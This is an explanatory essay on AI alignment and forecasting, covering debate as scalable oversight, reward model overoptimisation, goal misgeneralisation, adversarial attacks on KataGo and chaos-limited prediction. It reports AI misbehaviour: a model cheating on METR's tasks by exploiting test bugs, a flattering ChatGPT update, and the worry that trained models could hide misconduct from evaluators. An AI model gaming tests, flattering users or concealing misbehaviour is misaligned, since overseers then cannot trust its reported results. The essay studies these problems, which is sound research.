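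It is harder to answer the objection that an AI may be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. Christiano had argued that the AI would know to avoid torturing people, because we can tell that *U* would probably count torture as bad and the AI could reason at least as well as we can. A critic responded by replacing the brain recording in the definition with a cryptographic hash of it, a string that is easy to compute from the recording but practically impossible to turn back into it. A computer with unlimited power could still recover the recording by trying every possibility, so the new definition gives the same *H* and the same *U*. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that torture is probably bad according to *U*, but an AI that has only the formal definition cannot, unless it can break the hash.

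Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, and borrow their methods or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with modest computing power could form a usable model of a human from brain data. What the AI could ask was also unclear, since nobody knows how to formalise "torture". I find no complete answer to this in the exchange.

The hash example still shows that two definitions can be equivalent for an unlimited computer and very different for a real one.

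An AI might also do harm while it was still estimating *U*, for instance by turning everything within reach into computers to improve its estimate. One participant replied that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. But this assumes that the AI can already estimate *U* fairly well, which the hash example gives reason to doubt.

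Other critics doubted that the hypothetical person would reach good conclusions. Alone with an unlimited computer, she might put off the problem forever, become mentally ill or lose her original values. A small early choice about her surroundings could also affect everything that followed. Christiano replied that she could make her surroundings pleasant and create a community to work with. He conceded that a person who realised she was hypothetical might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

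*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the model of the brain is a moral decision. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but being able to go hungry may be part of why people care about suffering. Such details would not matter if nearly every path of reflection led to the same values. The paper considers this possible but not certain enough to bet the future on.

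Christiano later changed the proposal. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he treats the model of a boxed-in person as mostly superseded and gives more weight to the other main idea, finding out what someone would actually decide in favourable conditions. He also advises against defining values directly through a description of a mind. He considers an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want" less fragile, because the AI can ask people when the time comes.

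His *Indirect decision theory* applies the judgement to actions instead of whole worlds:

*U*′(*a*) = the rating a person would give to action *a* after ideal reflection.

The reflection then only needs to be as wise as the AI, because an AI cannot choose an action to bring about a consequence it cannot foresee.

A still later version replaces the virtual room with predictions of what real people, living under the AI's protection, would say about their own future. Those people can pass the decision on to their later selves. An AI capable of gaining power would need to be good at predicting people, so it should find these predictions easier than reasoning about *U*. But a long chain of such decisions may lead to a future that the AI considers very unlikely and has had little reason to model well. People in that future might also approve of it simply because it is theirs.

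Christiano has agreed that nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues a goal defined as abstractly as *U*. Developers usually train a system by scoring what it does, but nobody can compute the score *U* would assign.

### A weak judge and two strong debaters

A person could provide a usable score if she could judge answers she could not have worked out alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems to win.

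The paper uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much a debate could help. A polynomial-time judge takes at most about *n*^*k* steps on a question of length *n*, for some fixed *k*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which such a judge can check a reasonably short proof whenever the answer is yes. One example is whether a very large sudoku has a solution, because a completed grid is quick to check even if it was hard to find. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle using memory polynomial in *n*, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this.

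Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves from some chess position. A single AI that answers "yes" would have to show the judge how White beats every defence. If Black has about 30 legal moves per turn, that means covering around 30^40, or 10^59, sequences of replies. In a debate, the AI that answers "yes" plays one game as White against an AI that answers "no", and the judge checks that the moves are legal and looks at the result. If White can force a win, a perfect player of White will win this game whatever Black does; otherwise, a perfect player of Black will survive for 40 moves.

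Computer scientists can translate any PSPACE question into a game of this sort whose number of moves is polynomial in *n*. Optimal debate therefore lets a polynomial-time judge settle every question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks a single AI's answer can settle only questions in NP.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take far more computing power than any real system has. It also assumes that the judge applies her test without error and that the question has a formal answer. A debate in English before a human judge might meet none of these conditions. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the theorem does not prove that this holds with human judges.

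Debate also does not define the goal. The chess judge already knows what checkmate is. If two systems argue about which of two plans for a city is better, the argument eventually narrows to a small claim that the judge has to assess by her own standards. Debate can help her apply those standards to cases she could never have worked through, but if the standards are wrong, the verdict may be wrong too.

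Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two debaters that saw the whole image chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated the answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found less consistent benefits. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on other tasks it did not always beat letting the judge answer alone.

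Later theoretical work has tried to relax the assumption of perfect play. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the main obstacle, which is that a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but still lose because it cannot identify the faulty step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that can take exponentially many. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses hidden flaws more directly. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, and the process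 repeats on that smaller claim.

An example shows why this helps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and the estimator finds no flaw but gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw, and the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

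An honest prover with 1,000 equally delicate steps would face the same doubt. The result therefore depends on stability assumptions, roughly that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. Under those assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. It is unclear how many important questions have arguments this stable.

### Goals in ordinary language

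Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its formal specification might poorly match its makers' intentions. Large language models have changed part of this problem because they can work with informal instructions. If an office manager asks one to keep the office comfortable, it can list dampness and bad lighting as problems even though she mentioned neither.

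Her instruction is short only because the model already contains a lot of information about people. Let *K*(*g* | *m*) be the length of the shortest program that produces a goal *g* when it can consult a model *m*. This can be small even if *K*(*g*), the length without the model, is huge. The model gets the additional information mostly from human writing, and extracting it during training takes a great deal of computing. The computing-power argument is most convincing here, because more computing has helped to make goals usable that nobody could have written as a formula, although it could not have done so without the writing.

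Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's abilities should change people's views about how hard it is to specify human values. GPT-4 could already judge many everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so developers could use its answers as an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought some earlier writers on AI risk had expected such a function to be very difficult to obtain, but he did not claim that they had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

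Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always been worried about what an AI would prefer. Getting a system to model human values is different from getting it to act on them. Barnett accepted that a system might understand a goal without pursuing it, so the reply does not refute his narrower claim about specification. But the evidence for that claim comes mostly from ordinary cases. A powerful system that searched for the outcome GPT-4 would rate highest might find a strange one that GPT-4 rated highly by mistake.

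Ordinary language can also leave a goal partly undefined. AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in these documents. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

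The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Requests that had produced strong disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely as others to lead all five models to violate it frequently. Three other models judged whether responses complied, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Some of the original disagreements may reflect differences in training, but others came from principles that conflict or that can be interpreted in several ways. Computing power helped find these cases, since no team of people could have written so many requests by hand, but it cannot settle which principle should take priority if the specification's writers never decided.

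### Errors in learned objectives

Developers can also derive an objective from human judgements. They train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train another system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, its errors become part of the objective.

Some of these errors are visible even in one-word answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible single-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently, small changes in the wording of a question altered the rankings, and common words tended to score too highly.

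Errors like these matter more when a system searches harder for a high score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers to score well on the imitations. At first the true score rose along with the imitation's score, but with enough optimisation the true score began to fall.

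In one method, a system writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. The change in the true score then follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice is to pick from about 150 answers. Picking from about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

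Larger reward models made fewer harmful errors in these experiments, so more computing power helped make the objective more accurate. But more computing power also lets a system search further and find the errors that remain. Which effect is stronger depends on whether developers use the extra power for the reward model or for the search.

OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly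 off.

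## Can we know what a system will achieve without knowing what it will do?

People often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. The visitor who could not predict her friend's turns on the way to the airport was still sure enough they would arrive to have booked a flight. *Belief in Intelligence* points out that she doesn't even need to know the starting point to make this prediction, whereas most forecasts work forward from the present. If the friend lived on the other side of the city, every turn would be different, but the visitor would still expect to reach the airport.

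Instead, she needs to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, is a good enough planner, and knows the city well enough to drive across it. She can know all this without knowing which streets he will take. Alignment researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a capable agent will do while being confident of what it will achieve. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

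### A champion and a random player

Suppose a weak chess player watches Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, whom *Belief in Intelligence* calls Mr G. In each position she can only guess the move that looks best to her, so she would guess the same move whichever of them was playing. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore about the final position rather than his moves. She thinks the game is more likely to end in a win for Kasparov than in a draw or a win for Mr G. An enormous number of final positions would count as a win for Kasparov, but she is still making a real prediction, because he could lose.

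Her forecast of the result is more than the sum of many vague forecasts about moves. Imagine that she assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and that a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. She would expect the same from both programs on any single move, but she would still expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it.

The difference arises because she can't work out how good some moves are. Say she gives a strange knight move a 5% chance because she can't tell whether it is brilliant or a blunder. RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time in either case. Deep Blue nearly always plays it if it is brilliant and hardly ever if it is a blunder. So when Deep Blue makes the move, she should rate it more highly, and when RandomBlue makes it, she should expect the game to end sooner.

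One reader of the essay objected that Kasparov is like a pinball machine, since nobody can predict the ball's path but everybody knows that it ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that the two forecasts work differently. Someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point can calculate where it will finish, but the weak player cannot predict Kasparov's victory from her probabilities for his moves unless she also knows that he is trying to win.

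Chess ratings put numbers on forecasts like hers. In the Elo system, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

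The formula contains no information about moves. Suppose an observer can guess the stronger player's move one time in three, and the player makes 40 moves in a game. If the guesses are independent, her chance of getting them all right is 1 in 3^40, or about 1 in 10^19. If the stronger player leads by 800 points, she should still expect that player to score about 99 points from 100 games. A larger lead makes the result easier to predict, but it often makes the moves harder to predict, because the stronger player finds more moves that the observer would have missed.

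### Where Yampolskiy agrees

Yampolskiy proves by contradiction that nobody can predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person.

This means she cannot predict all of the system's decisions, but she could still predict many of them. A beginner can often foresee that a champion will take back a captured queen, and a champion with only one legal move has to play it. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can be better than random. He also accepts the other half of Vingean uncertainty, writing that people can typically predict what an intelligent system will do overall without knowing the steps in between, just as they predict ordinary physical processes without following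 the atoms.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. He reasons that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, was more hopeful about prediction. He suggested that if people knew what superintelligent machines valued, they could predict that the world would probably settle into whatever state contained the most of it.

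Developers have to rely on forecasts of this kind. Arbital notes that an AI system designing a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Human developers are in the same position with any program that is better than they are at its task, so they have to reason from the program's objective to the outcome.

That reasoning holds only if the system is competent in the situations it meets, it actually pursues the stated objective, and the objective covers everything that matters about the outcome. The friend in the car could fail on any of these conditions. He may not know that the bridge is closed. He may be taking the visitor to a surprise party instead. Or he may get her to the airport on time by driving past a school at 150 kilometres an hour.

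### Competence and the track record

People can judge a system's competence from its mechanism or from its record, as another comment on *Belief in Intelligence* notes. We know exactly how a thermostat chooses its actions. We know almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves, but we expect him to win because he has beaten ordinary masters before. Developers can read every number in a large neural network, but as with Kasparov, their confidence in it comes mainly from its results.

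A system's track record covers only the situations it has faced. KataGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It could compete with top professionals even when it chose moves without looking ahead. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat it in more than 97% of games when it was searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

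Researchers trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to the copy and see which moves it favoured, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. This let a weaker player predict much of what a stronger one would do. Vinge's Principle allows this because the weaker player used the stronger player's own network to make the predictions.

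Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and repeated the training. The new adversary let KataGo form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. It won 72% of games even when KataGo examined around ten million positions before each move.

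Neither adversary was good at Go, and amateurs beat both of them. Human experts learned to use the ring attack against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Elo ratings cannot describe these results because they place all players in a single order, while the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. By the Elo formula, an adversary that scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it. But KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary.

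The weakness looked easy to fix, because people can understand the ring attack and teach beginners to defend against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. For another, the researchers ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the improved KataGo.

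Both defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against new adversaries. The table shows results for five pairings of a defended program with a new adversary. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 version, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
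| December 2023 version, against a ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 version, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Version after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversaries also took little computing to develop. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing used to develop the program it beat. Most of the successful adversaries used some variant of the ring attack. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but a network that had learned to stop one often failed against another.

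For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat that program too, so the old design was not the cause. The researchers suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

The defences made adversaries take more computing to train and win less often when the hardened programs searched deeply. The newest network in the study dates from May 2024, so we cannot tell from it how well today's Go programs would hold up. But about 17 months of deliberate repair had not removed a weakness that amateurs can understand, in a game with simple rules and a clear objective.

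We can still predict with confidence that KataGo will beat a person playing normal Go. That prediction fails when somebody has searched for positions that KataGo handles badly. Anyone who predicts a system's success from its record therefore has to specify who or what it will face. Such predictions are least reliable when an opponent can practise against a copy of the system.

### When the system pursues something else

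KataGo played badly and lost games that its training had prepared it to win. A system can also play well but pursue something other than its stated objective. The best-known example is an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin on the way.

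Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that had merely coincided with the intended one during training. It differs from an error in a reward model because it can occur even when the reward is correct, as it did in the video game CoinRun.

More training of the same kind would not have helped. If an agent completes 10,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "go right" both predict every success, so the record gives no reason to prefer either explanation. We would learn more from a single level with the coin on the left. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and with a system that does many kinds of work, there may be many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

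The CoinRun agent missed the coin consistently, so an observer who had worked out that it was heading to the right could predict where it would end up. Other systems fail differently each time, so no objective, intended or not, predicts the outcome. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI models' error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next.

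They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. For example, suppose three offices should be at 20°C but have faulty heaters. The first office is at 24°C every day, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 16. The second is at 16°C on half the days and 24°C on the others. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16 and its error is also 16. The third alternates between 18°C and 26°C, which gives a bias of 2, a variance of 16 and an error of 20.

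Hägele and colleagues define *error incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 for the heater that is always too hot, 1 for the heater that is right on average, and 0.8 for the last heater. The measure applies to results, not the steps that lead to them. A chess program that won every game with different moves would have no error, so Vingean uncertainty about its moves would not count as incoherence.

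The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. For the programming problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

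For every model and task, errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, the researchers also split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. The longer half had more incoherent errors, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency).

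Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. With the last heater's numbers, averaging 16 attempts would reduce the variance from 16 to 1 and leave the squared bias at 4. Averaging works for exam questions, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it is often impractical for systems that act in the world, because people usually cannot reset the world and try again.

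### The dispute over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The conclusion drew heavy criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argued that the word "incoherence" invites misunderstanding, because it refers to the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not to the size of the error. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as almost perfectly "incoherent" despite almost never being wrong. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

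Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, apologised for sloppy language in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He agreed that the relationship between model size and inconsistent errors was complex, and called the relationship with task length "extremely robust". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues likewise describe the link between long tasks and inconsistent errors as their most robust finding, and say only that greater model size does not reliably make errors more coherent.

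Longer reasoning may go with more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model is answering. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Splitting the answers to each question by length cannot rule this out. This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning *causes* incoherence, but the correlation matters whatever its cause to a person who only wants to know whether to trust a long piece of work.

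A deeper problem is that a wrong goal and a lack of ability can produce the same bias. The smaller networks in the imitation experiment consistently missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and RobertM objects that this is no evidence about whether a capable system would aim at the wrong place. Similarly, the visitor's friend might take every guest to the railway station because he wants to, or because he has confused it with the airport. His bias is the same in both cases, but he is failing to pursue the objective only in the first. That case is more dangerous because he would keep taking guests to the station even after someone gave him a map.

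RobertM also complains that the study assumes away deceptive systems, which would behave well while researchers were measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system fits the framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome that people do not want and so would have high bias. This is correct as a definition, but a test can only measure the bias that a system shows during the test, so a low result would not rule out a deceptive system.

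The most useful defence of the study came from a commenter who compared the predictions of two theories of AI failure. If training produces a powerful general ability to reach goals but directs it at the wrong goal, as in CoinRun, failures should be consistent. If abilities and goals break down together in unfamiliar situations, failures should be inconsistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against the first theory. The same commenter thought they were "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems, which seems right because the models were far less capable than today's and every task had a clear target that researchers could check.

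With either kind of error, we can't infer the outcome from the objective, but the two call for different precautions. Repeating a task will expose variance because the results will differ, while exposing the CoinRun agent's mistake requires changing the conditions.

### What the objective leaves out

Even if a system is competent and pursues its stated objective, a forecast that it will succeed covers only what is in that objective. The visitor was right that she would reach the airport, but her forecast didn't cover the school. Consequences outside the objective are side effects, and Yampolskiy's point about unsafe paths applies to them. If most ways of reaching a goal do some harm, knowing that the system will reach it is not enough to conclude that the system is safe.

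Deep Blue's developers could ignore side effects because the program's only actions were chess moves. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers systems with more options. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do there. A beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, so the program is uncontainable for him on the board. It is still cognitively containable in the wider world, because he knows that it will not do things like knock the board over.

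Containment depends on how many options a system has as well as how intelligent it is. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for the person to play perfectly too. A system that is less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches a part of the possibilities that they handle badly. The Go adversaries beat KataGo in a similar way.

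Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when people would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. A man in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. He would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because he did not know the facts that make it work. He could have predicted that a modern engineer would cool the house, but he could not have listed the machine's other effects, such as using electricity or dripping on a neighbour.

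Greater ability therefore makes people more confident that a system will reach its stated objective, but less able to foresee what else will happen along the way. How much harder this is to foresee depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that chemistry is well enough understood for us to be sure that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. We can't be as sure about the limits of human psychology, because people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Where it is possible to prove limits on a system's behaviour, those limits hold even if nobody can predict its strategy.

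A recent attempt to measure an AI model shows how much can depend on what an objective leaves out. The research organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the horizon does not measure how long the model itself can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

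In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model under the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task does not allow. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
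|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row and only the definition of success changes. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

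If success means a high score, the forecast that a capable model would succeed was correct. But the people who wrote the tasks wanted the model to solve each problem within the expected limits, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did. METR's definition of cheating covers two different failures. In the first, the written objective is incomplete, and the model exploits a bug that nobody had thought to forbid. In the second, the model uses a strategy that the task explicitly forbids. A more carefully written task might prevent the first failure but would do little about the second. METR believes that the exact wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

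The evaluation was not fully independent, since OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misconduct was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected more worrying tendencies. A later model with a cleaner record would not automatically reassure METR. That model might have stopped cheating, or training might have made it better at avoiding detection, and METR says that ordinary pre-release tests cannot show which.

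## How far ahead can a complex system be predicted?

A passenger who trusts her driver can predict her arrival without knowing the route, because the driver has a destination. A weather forecaster has to work forward from measurements of today's weather, because the atmosphere has no destination. Those measurements contain errors, and in many systems such errors grow over time.

Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart. If the system has sensitivity to initial conditions, the copies drift apart until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. While the distance is still small, it grows roughly exponentially:

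distance after time *t* ≈ δ*e*^(λ*t*).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. When λ is negative, as for a marble settling in a bowl, differences shrink and a rough measurement is enough. Roughly speaking, a system is chaotic when λ is positive and its states stay within bounds.

Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The error reaches Δ at the time *T* for which δ*e*^(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

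*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant. Because λ is an average, *T* is an estimate, and some starting states become unpredictable sooner than others. Ganguly also argues that no reasoning system could work out its own horizon for every possible environment. Ganguly only sketches the proof, and a forecaster interested in one system can estimate their horizon for it by checking their past forecasts.

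Halving λ doubles the horizon, but halving the starting error adds only (ln 2)/λ, however long the horizon already is, because the starting error enters the formula through a logarithm.

Chaotic systems differ widely in how soon forecasts of them fail. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares systems by their Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For chaos in neurons, it is typically less than a second. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there does not limit any forecast that people now alive could check.

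### A one-line chaotic system

The logistic map is a rule that turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into another such number:

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. An error grows almost fourfold in one step when *x* is near 0 or 1, and shrinks when *x* is near 0.5. Substituting *x* = sin²θ shows that errors double on average. The next value is then 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle and any error in it, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step.

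If we know the starting value to within 10^-6 and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000)/0.693, or about 17 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise, with an error of 10^-9, extends the horizon to about 27 steps. It adds only 10 steps because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To forecast 100 steps ahead, we would need to know the starting value to about 31 decimal places.

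### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The same reasoning applies to a simplified pinball table. Three discs of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least *L* = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces without losing speed, and nobody touches it.

Imagine two paths that approach a disc in parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart. They strike the curved surface at slightly different places, where its slope differs by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. A bounce doubles that difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least

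2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d*

apart. The uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

An initial uncertainty of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. With a more realistic initial uncertainty of a tenth of a millimetre, this happens by the fourth bounce.

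The calculation optimistically assumes that we know the ball's starting speed and direction exactly. The width of an atom is a practical limit on precision, since nobody can make a ball or a disc smoother than its atoms allow. Quantum mechanics sets a much smaller limit, around 10^-17 metres for an 80-gram ball moving at walking pace, but reaching it would let us predict only about ten more bounces. People dispute what this shows about a pinball player's skill, because a player can touch the ball.

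### The weather

Meteorologists have measured prediction horizons more thoroughly than anyone else. The best-known figure, two weeks, is usually credited to Edward Lorenz, who discovered chaos in a simple weather model. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it instead to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled in about five days. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" in 1969. On this account, the two-week limit is a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s rather than a value fixed by physical law.

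Later researchers estimated the limit with twin experiments, in which they ran one weather model several times from almost identical starting states and noted when the runs differed as much as randomly chosen days of the same season. The model stands in for the atmosphere, so forecast errors can come only from differences between the starting states. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, using the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, which divided the globe into cells about 9 km across. From each of six dates, they ran ten 20-day forecasts with realistic differences between the starting states and ten more with differences a tenth as large.

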